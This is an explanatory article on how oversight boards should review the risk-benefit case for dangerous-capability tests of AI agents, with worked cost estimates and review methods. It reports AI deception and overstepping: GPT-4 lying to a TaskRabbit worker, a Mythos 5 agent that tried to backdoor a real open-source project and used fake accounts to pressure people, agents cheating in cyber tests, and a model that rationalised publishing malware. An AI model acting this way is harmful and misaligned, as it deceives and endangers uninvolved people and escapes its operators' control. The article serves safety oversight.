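# Independent oversight boards for risky AI evaluations: how they check a risk-benefit case and what makes the review effective

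## Evaluations that carry risk, and the boards that review them

An oversight board for AI evaluations is a group outside a testing project that reviews whether a planned test of an AI system is worth the risk of running it. These tests check whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a computer network or keep itself running on rented servers without human help. Companies and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model and how tightly to guard it. The most direct way to learn whether a system can do something dangerous is to let it try, so the tests themselves can cause harm.

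A *developer* is the company that builds the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An *evaluator* is the organisation that tests it. Evaluators may be private, like the nonprofit METR, or public, like the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer that tests its own model is also an evaluator. The next section covers AISI's July 2026 incident.

The *added risk* of a test is the risk it creates beyond what would exist without it. If a developer is about to release a model to millions of people regardless, an evaluator who lets the same model browse the web for an afternoon, under supervision, adds very little risk. An evaluator who first trains the model to be better at hacking adds more. The oversight board reviews the *risk-benefit case*, which is the evaluator's written argument, with evidence, that the expected benefit of a test justifies its added risk. It is related to the *safety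 case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's capability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to use that capability. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* addresses only capability. The paper's list of capabilities to test for includes cyber-offence, deception, manipulation, help with acquiring weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of its environment, earns money and runs copies of itself. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own.

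Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. So evaluators often test a version without the refusals, or find ways around them. They also do this because safeguards fail. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card (a safety document that accompanies a model) attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its mitigations were limited and in some cases brittle. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing before safeguards are added, even where adversaries are extremely unlikely to get around them, because somebody has to prepare for the worst case. The same paper recommends treating any result as a lower bound, because an undiscovered prompting technique might bring out more capability.

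*Elicitation* is bringing out the most a model can do, through tools, prompting, further training or the removal of safeguards. A reassuring result means little if the attempt was half-hearted, so conscientious evaluators are under pressure to try harder and to use more dangerous configurations.

Making an evaluation more realistic can also make it riskier. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, pointed out that the usual benchmarks consist of short, self-contained exercises, such as multiple-choice questions, while risk depends on what a system does in a real environment. They gave their models a command line, a web browser and, for some tasks, live accounts with cloud-computing and email providers. An evaluator can put such an agent in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems.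 But a perfectly sealed sandbox has no real websites or people in it, so the evaluator can't learn everything they wanted to.

### Four ways a test can add risk

Shevlane and colleagues describe both the hazards and the benefits of testing. Their headings differ slightly from those used here, and they do not discuss what participants might learn.

**The agent acts on real people or systems.** The evaluator may intend an action but misjudge its effect, or the agent may take an *out-of-scope action*, one beyond the task and limits its operators had in mind. In an extreme case described by Shevlane and colleagues, a badly managed test of whether a model can proliferate could end with the model proliferating. An incompetent agent can cause trouble too. In one run described by Kinniment and colleagues, an agent was told to make sure its own control program would restart after a failure. It guessed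 the program's location wrongly, then issued a command that would have shut the program down. Nothing happened because the agent could reach only a simulated copy.

**Elicitation creates a more dangerous model or tool.** An evaluator who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on selected data) to find the limit of its hacking ability produces a model that is better at hacking, which somebody could steal or misuse. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished between applying off-the-shelf methods to an existing model and doing work original enough that an academic conference might accept it. They compared the more original work to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities in order to study them, and suggested that such work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. How much further training matters in practice is uncertain, but one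 comparison by Kinniment and colleagues is suggestive. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful, completed a few more of their tasks than an early version had, although nobody had trained it for those tasks.

**Results or methods spread.** This is an *information hazard*, a risk that arises because true information becomes known. A result can be hazardous simply by showing that something is possible. Shevlane and colleagues repeated the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Someone could also train a model on the test questions, or use the elicitation techniques to get similar behaviour out of a similar model. Competitors who learn of the results may conclude that they are falling behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. Information can get out through security breaches as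 well as publication. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and, in a later incident, attackers systematically probed the organisation's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information.

**Human participants come to harm or gain dangerous skills.** Google DeepMind built a game in which a model steers an unaware conversation partner into saying a chosen word. Shevlane and colleagues cited emotional distress among crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, as a mundane example of harm. Participants can also gain dangerous skills. To measure how much a model helps novices with hazardous laboratory work, an evaluator has to let novices try it, and those who succeed leave with new knowledge. Universities and hospitals have institutional review boards (IRBs), which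 must approve research on human subjects before it starts. IRBs exist to protect participants, so they are less obviously suited to cases where the danger is to everyone else.

The four require different precautions. An overseer can halt a run to stop the agent's next action, but this doesn't help once a technique has been published or a participant has learned a skill.

### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

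The clearest example of a board set up for this kind of problem comes from ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes ran the team, and Paul Christiano, the head of ARC, advised it. In December 2023 the team became a separate organisation called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

ARC Evals tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment and colleagues defined this as the ability to make money, use it to obtain computing power, install a copy of the model and its supporting software on new machines, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another, all without help. They deliberately left out the ability of a system to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because they also wanted to know how much danger there would be if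 the weights had already leaked.

The episode that drew the most attention involved TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. ARC wanted to see how the model would deal with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to tell people from programs, because a replicating model would encounter them repeatedly. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the TaskRabbit worker asked GPT-4 a half-joking question. In reasoning hidden from the worker, GPT-4 noted that it should not reveal it was a robot, then replied deceptively. The same account says the full technical report shows that the performance relied on heavy human scaffolding. ARC concluded that GPT-4 lacked the technical understanding and reliability to replicate on its own.

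The fuller report, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes a more systematic exercise with four agents built from three language models. Each agent was given twelve tasks, for 48 runs in total. The easiest task was to find a password in a filesystem, and the hardest included fine-tuning another language model to handle longer texts and stealing a particular student's Harvard login with a phishing email (a fraudulent message that tricks its reader into giving up a password). One agent's starting prompt gave it the ultimate goal "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". Agents often refused tasks. When one did, a human overseer edited the refusal into a statement that it would make a plan, and let it continue. The phishing run needed ten such edits, about 6% of the agent's actions.

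The precautions relied mostly on human overseers, who checked actions that would affect the real world before allowing them, and sometimes blocked an action and made up a plausible result. The student had agreed to take part, and overseers would have redirected any phishing email to themselves. In general, they had instructions to intercept messages to people outside the project. ARC Evals described the same procedure more simply on its early home page, as running a step if it is safe and legal and simulating the result if it could do real-world harm. The TaskRabbit exchange does not fit this pattern well, because a member of the public received the messages and evidently did not know what was sending them, or they would have had no reason to ask.

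The agents posed little threat. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, across four of the twelve tasks. The phishing agent researched a different person with the target's name, built an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page, and got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. The researchers judged all four agents far from capable of autonomous replication.

In hindsight, the tests were mostly safe to run, mainly because the models were weak. But the tests were meant to measure that weakness, so an evaluator could not fully rely on it beforehand. Kinniment and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their 2023 study by choosing tasks easier than actual replication. A system able to replicate would almost certainly pass most of them, and a weaker system would show warning signs first. Combined with an overseer checking consequential steps, this seems a reasonable approach for slow and clumsy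 agents. It is less clear that one person reading along would be enough for a fast and capable agent.

ARC Evals said publicly that its experiments could cause harm without proper supervision, and that publishing its methods in full could make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. Kinniment and colleagues therefore withheld the code for their agents, but published starting prompts and transcripts of the runs.

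Some of the published criticism came from people close to ARC. Shevlane and colleagues, including Christiano, used the TaskRabbit exchange as their example of a test that exposes the outside world to a model, and said that groups running evaluations should establish safety protocols where necessary. *AI Finds A Way* argues that a system that can talk to people can have great influence if it can persuade them to act on its behalf, whatever other sandboxing is in place. Among ARC's precautions, intercepting emails prevents this if the overseer catches every one, but the risk remains when the model is allowed to converse with a stranger.

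Kinniment and colleagues also warned that their reassuring result might not last. They said that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, and that better software around the model, or further training, could change the result even for the current one. A paper released by March 2025 makes the opposite claim in its title, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). It also reports that every version of OpenAI's o1 model that OpenAI tested had failed the two main tasks related to self-replication, so the question was not settled then. METR's website gives a smaller sign of change. ARC Evals' early home page listed finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things that AI would probably be able to do one day. A footnote on METR's "About" page of November 2026 says that METR has dropped this item because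 AI systems can now do it.

### The Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee

ARC Evals set up a board and published its short charter on the *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* page. Three provisions make up most of the charter.

First, ARC Evals keeps "primary responsibility" for making sure that its activities do not impose unreasonable risk on society. The committee is there to help it meet that responsibility and to hold it to account if it does not. ARC Evals therefore could not defend a bad decision by saying that the committee had raised no objection.

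The charter's standard for acceptable risk has two parts. The risks must be small compared with those that AI developers themselves impose, and there must be commensurate benefits. The comparison with developers is appealing because an evaluator exists to reduce the danger from developers' models and shouldn't become a comparable source of danger. But the limit it sets rises as developers take more risk. Suppose a developer's release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, and a test that adds one in a hundred thousand counts as small beside it. If developers become ten times more reckless, a test ten times as risky also passes, even though the public now faces more risk from both. The board must then rely mainly on the requirement of commensurate benefits, which is much harder to check. The charter's statement of the standard gives no method for weighing benefits against risks.

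Under the last provision, the committee was to advise ARC Evals on the decisions and activities "with highest potential for catastrophic damages". It could not legally bind or represent the organisation, but it could publicly criticise ARC Evals' decisions when it believed the organisation had failed in its responsibility. Unlike some boards in other fields, it could not veto a project. Its leverage came from the prospect of embarrassment, which can influence an organisation whose usefulness depends on outsiders trusting its judgement.

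The committee's scope does not cover all four kinds of added risk described earlier. A committee concerned with catastrophe would consider an agent that might copy itself, a model trained to be dangerous, or a method that could help an attacker, but it probably would not have considered the case of the TaskRabbit worker. The passage that grants the committee's powers also leaves some practical matters open, such as who decides which plans reach the committee and what documents its members see.

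The charter introduces a list of initial members, but web searches turn up no names, no founding date, and no advice or criticism that the committee issued. Two clues suggest, but don't prove, that it was founded in 2023. The charter uses the name ARC Evals, which the organisation stopped using on 4 December 2023, and its opening sentence appears word for word in the post where ARC Evals announced its first public report on these tests.

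It is also unclear whether the committee still exists. Its charter page is on METR's website but still uses the organisation's old name. After the name change, METR's home page listed Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers to the project and did not mention a committee. The "About" page from November 2026 does not mention one either, although it has a heading for advisers and a statement on conflicts of interest. METR's news list starts in June 2023 and is detailed enough to include a change of executive director, but it has no entry for the committee's creation, work or end. The most likely explanation is that the committee lapsed around the time ARC Evals became METR. However, a committee that gave its advice in private would leave much the same record as one that never met.

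### Auditors, release committees and other bodies

A board of this kind is easy to confuse with other bodies that do similar work. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram and is not involved in testing models.

An outside auditor of a developer is closer to an oversight board. Shevlane and colleagues described an external model audit as an evaluation by an independent party that informs a judgement about whether a model is safe to train or deploy. METR, which now does a lot of work in this area, published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026 of all or part of risk reports in which Anthropic assessed the dangers of its own models. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, and a METR employee did the same at OpenAI with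 someone from Redwood Research. All this work examines the developer, whereas an oversight board in the sense used here would examine METR. It would ask whether spending three weeks finding holes in a monitoring system was worth the risk that the details might leak, and what METR did to prevent that.

METR's rules on conflicts of interest also concern auditing. METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models, and that it discloses any conflict it cannot remove. These rules give readers a reason to trust what METR says about a company, but they do not address whether METR's own tests are safe.

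Some companies also have internal committees that review model releases. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, recommends whether the development or deployment of a model should go ahead. Such a committee belongs to the company whose product it reviews, and it decides what to do with a finished model, often after seeing test results. An oversight board for evaluations reviews a test before anyone runs it. A developer that runs dangerous-capability evaluations on its own models could use both, since a council that approves a release has not necessarily looked at how the company's testers behaved during the evaluations.

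## What a risk-benefit case for an evaluation must contain

A board that reviews a test before anyone runs it depends on what the evaluator has written down. If the evaluator leaves out, say, a cheaper way of getting the same answer, the board may not think to ask about it. A complete risk-benefit case has nine parts:

1. The decision that the result would inform, such as whether a developer releases a model next month, or how tightly it guards a model already on sale.
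2. The chance that the result changes that decision. This is close to zero if the developer will release the model whatever the test finds. It is also low if the test is too weak to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.
3. The harm averted if the decision does change, meaning the damage expected under the old decision minus the damage expected under the new one.
4. What existing evidence already shows. Earlier tests may have settled the question, in which case a new one adds risk for nothing. They may also show how agents tend to behave during tests.
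5. Each route to harm, with its likelihood and severity. The four kinds of added risk in the previous section make a reasonable checklist.
6. The safeguards, and the evidence that they work. A plan to have somebody watch the agent is a safeguard. A trial in which the watcher caught planted misbehaviour is evidence.
7. Safer designs that the evaluator considered, and the reasons for rejecting them.
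8. Who bears the risk, and whether those people know about it and have agreed to it.
9. What remains once the safeguards are in place, including whatever the evaluator does not know.

### How the parts apply to a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows what some of these parts look like in practice. It reports an experiment on whether AI models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

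Models scored well on written biology tests, but the few published studies of hands-on laboratory work had been very small or short, which left a gap in the evidence. The decision at stake was less definite, because Hong and colleagues presented the trial as evidence for biosecurity policy in general and did not tie it to the release of a particular model.

The chance that a result changes anything depends partly on whether the test can detect an effect. The experimenters planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence of three tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The experimenters learned this afterwards, but a reviewer could have asked beforehand how likely the trial would be to detect an effect if far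 fewer people succeeded than expected.

To reduce the risk, the experimenters used unrelated, low-risk materials for the different tasks, including a harmless virus and a non-pathogenic strain of bacteria, so nobody worked through the steps on a dangerous organism. This made the study somewhat less realistic. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that participants never joined the steps into one continuous project, and that the results therefore don't show whether a beginner could carry out such a project alone.

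The paper reports that Advarra, a commercial institutional review board (IRB), approved the trial's protocol and every amendment to it. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board. The acknowledgements also thank two members of an Institutional Biosafety Committee, a body that oversees work with biological materials, but the main text does not describe what it reviewed. Together these bodies covered a good deal, including the information hazard, which an IRB would not normally handle, but the paper does not describe any of them weighing the trial's overall benefit against its overall risk.

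### Weighing benefit against risk

The evaluator can put the two sides into one comparison:

> Run the test if (chance of changing the decision × harm averted) > (added risk from incidents + added risk from elicitation + added risk from information hazards)

Each risk on the right is the probability of an event multiplied by the average damage if it happens, estimated with the safeguards in place. Incidents include harm to participants and anything an agent does to outside people or systems.

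Suppose a developer plans to release a model next month, and an evaluator wants to fine-tune a copy and measure how well it can attack computer networks. The figures here are invented. The evaluator estimates a 2% chance that the result will persuade the developer to delay the release and add safeguards, which would prevent £50 million of damage, so the expected benefit is £1 million.

The test also carries three risks. There is a 1% chance that the agent attacks a real system, at an average cost of £20 million, a 0.01% chance that somebody steals the fine-tuned copy and does £1 billion of damage with it, and a 1% chance that the method leaks and helps attackers do £10 million of damage. Their expected costs are £200,000, £100,000 and £100,000. The benefit exceeds the £400,000 total, so the test goes ahead.

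All of these estimates are uncertain, and a board needs to know which error would reverse the answer. For each estimate, the table gives an invented range and the value at which the answer would reverse if the other inputs stayed the same.

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the result changes the decision | 2% | 1% to 4% | below 0.8% |
| Harm averted | £50 million | £25 million to £100 million | below £20 million |
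| Chance of an incident | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | above 4% |
| Chance that somebody steals the fine-tuned model | 0.01% | 0.001% to 0.05% | above 0.07% |
| Chance that the method leaks | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | above 7% |

Only the chance of an incident has a range that includes the value at which the result would change. If that chance were 10%, incidents alone would cost an expected £2 million, twice the benefit. The board should therefore spend most of its time on that estimate, or ask for safeguards that lower the chance. But changing one input at a time can mislead. If the chance of changing the decision and the harm averted were both at the bottom of their ranges, the benefit would fall to £250,000 and the case would fail the test.

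The formula also leaves out the harm done when a result changes a decision for the worse, for example when a weak test reassures a developer who was right to worry. The evaluator should subtract that harm from the benefit. Multiplying probability by damage also treats a tiny chance of catastrophe the same as a large chance of a nuisance and ignores who gets hurt, so the case has to cover severity and the people at risk separately.

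### AISI's cyber tests of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI misjudged the risk of an incident in a test comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent attempts a task such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

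Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. Most came from one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was connected to its simulated target. It tried to get malicious code into the project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer (the person who decides which code goes in) to accept it. The people it targeted had no connection with AISI. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), which summarises AISI's technical report.

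An outsider, whom SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identified as a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned publicly that the code was malicious. Two accounts argued with him, both run by the agent. He told Reuters that he didn't realise this and began to doubt his conclusion, until he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected the code.

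AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but its technical report, as relayed by The Hacker News, does record real-world effects. Malicious code from the agent ran briefly in an isolated environment where an outsider was examining it. In a separate run, an agent placed malicious files in 145 code repositories on GitHub, a platform where developers share software. The files ran in at least 53 of GitHub's automated containers, although AISI found no sign that anything escaped them. GitHub suspended the account. Several strangers also received deceptive messages, and at least one spent time arguing with software that he took for people.

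AISI's security team noticed the out-of-scope behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, and nobody had been monitoring the evaluation itself with purpose-built tools.

AISI named several causes besides the open internet and the lack of dedicated monitoring. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs staff had given them faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules. SC Media reported that agents on one range had received the prompt for the other, easier range. Faulty instructions do not explain every case, because some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Pinsent Masons'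 *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* noted another factor from the technical report: nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI explained that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends.

### How often each model went out of scope

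AISI published the number of runs for Mythos 5 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that Sol's two out-of-scope actions came from a single run. That leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5. Anthropic's later analysis gives the same number, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

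| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

These rates are more informative than the count of 17 actions against two, because a single agent on a long run can take many actions. However, The Hacker News pointed out that the technical report does not establish that AISI tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent. One Mythos 5 agent left a login credential in public, and agents in three other runs found and used it, including the agent in the affected GPT-5.6 Sol run. Without that credential, Sol might have had no affected runs.

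The count of zero out-of-scope runs for the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that went out of scope as often as Mythos 5 would still stay in scope in all of nine independent runs about one time in eight.

The faulty instructions also make the rates hard to apply to other tests, because an evaluator that checks its instructions properly might see fewer incidents with the same model. XenoSpectrum reported that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with faulty instructions, the agent tried to attack a route that those instructions had put off limits. AISI counted these attempts separately from the 19 actions on the live internet, so the two sets of ten runs are different.

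In October 2026, Anthropic and AISI each published a further analysis. XenoSpectrum reported that both found much less of this behaviour in newer models but differed on the reason. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised they were being evaluated.

The difference matters to a board estimating the chance of an incident, because an improvement that comes from training may carry over to the next test, while one that comes from recognition may depend on the details of each test. Recognition can also make the model's behavior worse. In one of Anthropic's own evaluations, described by The Hacker News, Mythos 5 first judged that publishing malicious software to a real public library was unacceptable, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the software.

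### The case a board should have seen

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, but it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A board reviewing the exercise on 24 July, the day before the trouble started, could have had most of the facts it needed to reconsider that decision.

The evaluator would first have had to explain the benefit. AISI runs such tests to learn what models can do before more capable ones reach the public, and this one compared two cyber ranges. The result would therefore have informed AISI's choice of tools more directly than any decision about a particular model. Anthropic was already selling Mythos 5 to a restricted set of customers for cybersecurity work. The benefit might still have been large, because a better range could improve many later decisions, but the evaluator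 would have had to explain, step by step, how the comparison would help prevent some harm.

Existing evidence pointed to a substantial chance of an incident. By 22 July AISI had published results on cheating in its own cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five models broke the rules in some runs, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, and that AISI considered these figures lower bounds. In one case, staff had misconfigured a task so that no solution existed, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to get at AISI's evaluation infrastructure. A similar incident happened a few days later. On 21 July OpenAI had confirmed that its own models, during an evaluation, were behind an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

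The cheating results could also have misled a board, because Mythos 5 was not among the five models. Its relative Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five, and a board that assumed Mythos 5 would behave the same way would have been badly wrong. Cheating also weakens the benefit case for open internet access, because an agent that finds a solution online can appear more capable than it is.

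On safeguards, AISI would have had to admit in its case that it had no dedicated monitoring and that nothing technical stopped an agent from contacting strangers. Its own sandboxing guidelines recommended fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation. AISI said it left internet access open because the agents needed to download tools. Restricting them to a list of approved sites might have met that need, but it would have made the evaluation somewhat less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet. The Hacker News reported that work on such a list had been in AISI's backlog since April, at a lower priority than building harder ranges. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it would also have had to explain why this one was an exception.

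Running fewer tests at first would also have been safer. If each Mythos 5 run had an independent 21% chance of going out of scope, there was about a 90% chance that at least one of the first ten would do so. Staff who stopped after ten runs and read the transcripts would probably have found the problem before starting the other 33. This wouldn't have protected anyone affected by the first ten runs, so network restrictions would still have been necessary.

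The risk from elicitation was modest by comparison, because AISI removed filters with the developers' agreement. The information hazard was also manageable. AISI left account and repository names out of its report, although journalists later identified the project and the student.

The case would have been weakest on who bore the risk. The student whom ARC Evals chose as a phishing target in 2023 had agreed to take part, as had everyone in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The open-source developers had not agreed, and AISI could not have asked them because nobody knew whom the agents would pick. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on human vigilance. AISI could not honestly have listed that vigilance as one of its safeguards, because it depended on strangers.

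The original judgement went out of date as agents became more capable. In 2023, one of ARC Evals' agents got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting, so giving it internet access carried little risk. Giving the same access to an agent that can keep up a deception for more than a day is far more dangerous, because harm is more likely and could be more severe. A written case can guard against outdated estimates by stating which models each estimate covers. A board would then see at once that an estimate made for an earlier generation did not apply to Mythos 5.

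It is unclear whether a board would have refused the exercise, as opinions of it differed. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said of this and similar incidents, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets, whereas AISI said it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity.

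The cheating results were available beforehand, although it is easier to call something predictable after it has happened. The most defensible decision on 24 July would have been to approve the exercise on condition that AISI restricted the network and watched the runs. AISI later paused its highest-risk cyber tests and made similar changes, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

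### Whether risk should be small beside the developers' own

A board also needs a standard for how much risk is too much. ARC Evals' charter compares an evaluator's risks with the risks developers impose, so it permits more risk as developers become more reckless.

A defender of the charter can reply that an evaluator is responsible only for the risk it adds, and that testing is more valuable when the developer is reckless because there is more harm to prevent. Suppose the developer in the invented example above becomes ten times as reckless, and the harm prevented rises from £50 million to £500 million. The expected benefit then rises from £1 million to £10 million, so it is reasonable to accept more added risk.

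This is a good argument for the formula, but it doesn't justify the comparison with developers. The benefit rises only if the developer still takes the result into account, and a reckless developer may not. If the chance that the result changes the developer's decision falls from 2% to 0.05%, the expected benefit is £250,000, which is less than the £400,000 of added risk. The test should then not run, even though the comparison with developers has become ten times more permissive. The charter's requirement for commensurate benefits could still block the test, but the comparison would not have contributed to that decision.

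The comparison has two other weaknesses. Twenty evaluators could each add 1% to the risk from developers and call that share small, though together they would add 20%. Almost any harm short of a catastrophe also looks small compared with the risk from releasing a powerful model, so an attack on one open-source project would hardly count, even though it would harm the project's maintainer. A board would do better to apply the formula to added risk and to set a separate ceiling on that risk that does not depend on what developers do.

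### Apollo Research's policy on gain-of-function work

Some evaluators have published standards of their own. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, set one out in an early statement on security that it expected to revise. It used the term "gain-of-function research" for work that assesses dangerous capabilities not yet seen in models, under strong controls. Apollo considered such work sometimes necessary before a developer releases a model, and made four commitments:

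- It would run an experiment only if the benefits "clearly outweigh" the harms.
- In many cases it would break a dangerous behaviour into smaller components that are much less dangerous separately.
- It would not actively train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour, such as training a very capable model to try to take over the world in order to see how far it gets.
- Where the stakes were high, it would consult outside experts in AI and security, so as not to decide alone.

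Apollo also said that such research should especially avoid models advanced enough to risk escaping their controlled environment and causing severe harm.

The word "clearly" makes the first commitment stricter than the formula, which a test can pass by any margin, however small. Requiring a clear margin is sensible when an evaluator estimates the benefits of its own work, because it may be too optimistic. The refusal to train models for catastrophic behaviour is stricter still, because no estimated benefit can override it.

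Breaking a behaviour into components and testing each one can help evaluators find a safer design, but it does not suit every question. For example, AISI uses cyber ranges to see how far a model gets through a multi-step intrusion. Separate tests of each step would not show whether an agent can connect them.

The policy leaves most of the judgement with Apollo. It does not define high stakes, and it commits Apollo to consulting outside experts but not to following their advice. Apollo also controls publication. Every new project starts as secret, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify doing so. By default the director decides, in consultation with the people who proposed the project. Apollo said it might later give trusted outsiders a say in that decision.

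## How a board tests the argument

A risk-benefit case can contain all nine parts and still be wrong. The evaluator may have relied on a false assumption, or concluded more than the evidence supports. The board has to find such mistakes even though the evaluator knows the project better. Safety engineers have paid less attention to reading documents like these than to writing them. Spriggs (2019), in *Sufficient Assurance?*, observed that events of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a UK network of safety engineers, had often covered how to present assurance but never how to receive it.

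### Five steps for reading a case

The safety engineer Tim Kelly set out a staged method in "Reviewing Assurance Arguments" (2007), and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) contains a version of it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram of claims, reasoning and evidence, but the method works equally well on prose. The standard lists four steps and then describes a fifth, auditing the evidence. A board could apply these steps to an evaluation as follows.

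1. Understand the argument. Members identify the main claim, the claims that support it, the assumptions and the evidence. If they can't restate the argument in a few sentences, they send it back.
2. Check its form. Members look for claims without support, evidence without a purpose, and circular reasoning. An evaluator argues in a circle if it calls a test safe because the model is too weak to do harm, when the test exists to find out how weak the model is.
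3. Check that it says enough. Authors often jump from a precaution to a conclusion. "The agent runs on a virtual machine, so the test is safe" leaves out which systems the virtual machine protects. In AISI's July exercise, virtual machines protected AISI's other systems but did nothing for the open-source developers.
4. Try to defeat it. Members look for facts that would make the conclusion doubtful, including facts that the evaluator left out.
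5. Audit the evidence. Members check that each item exists, that it supports the claim, and that competent people or reliable tools produced it.

The later steps take more effort and subject knowledge, and an argument may look weak at step 4 only because its author explained it badly. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group therefore advises reviewers to stop when an early step fails. It also recommends reviewing a case in stages while the author is still writing it. For an evaluation, this would let the board object to a design before anyone builds the test environment.

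A board for AI evaluations has good reason to start the audit sooner than the standard suggests, because many of the important assumptions concern how computers are set up and are easy to check. Members can ask for those checks at step 1 and continue reading while they wait.

### Three kinds of defeater

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, distinguishes three kinds, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as that Tweety is a penguin. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as that Tweety is a bat. An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but gives a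 reason to doubt the inference, such as that Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still too young.

In an evaluation, the claim might be that an agent cannot reach any system outside the exercise, and the evidence might be a connection test that found no route out.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Logs from an earlier run show the agent exchanging data with a public website |
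| Undermining | The evidence | A contractor rebuilt the environment after the connection test, so the result describes a setup that no longer exists |
| Undercutting | The inference | The test was sound and found no open route, but the agent can exploit a flaw in the software that keeps it isolated |

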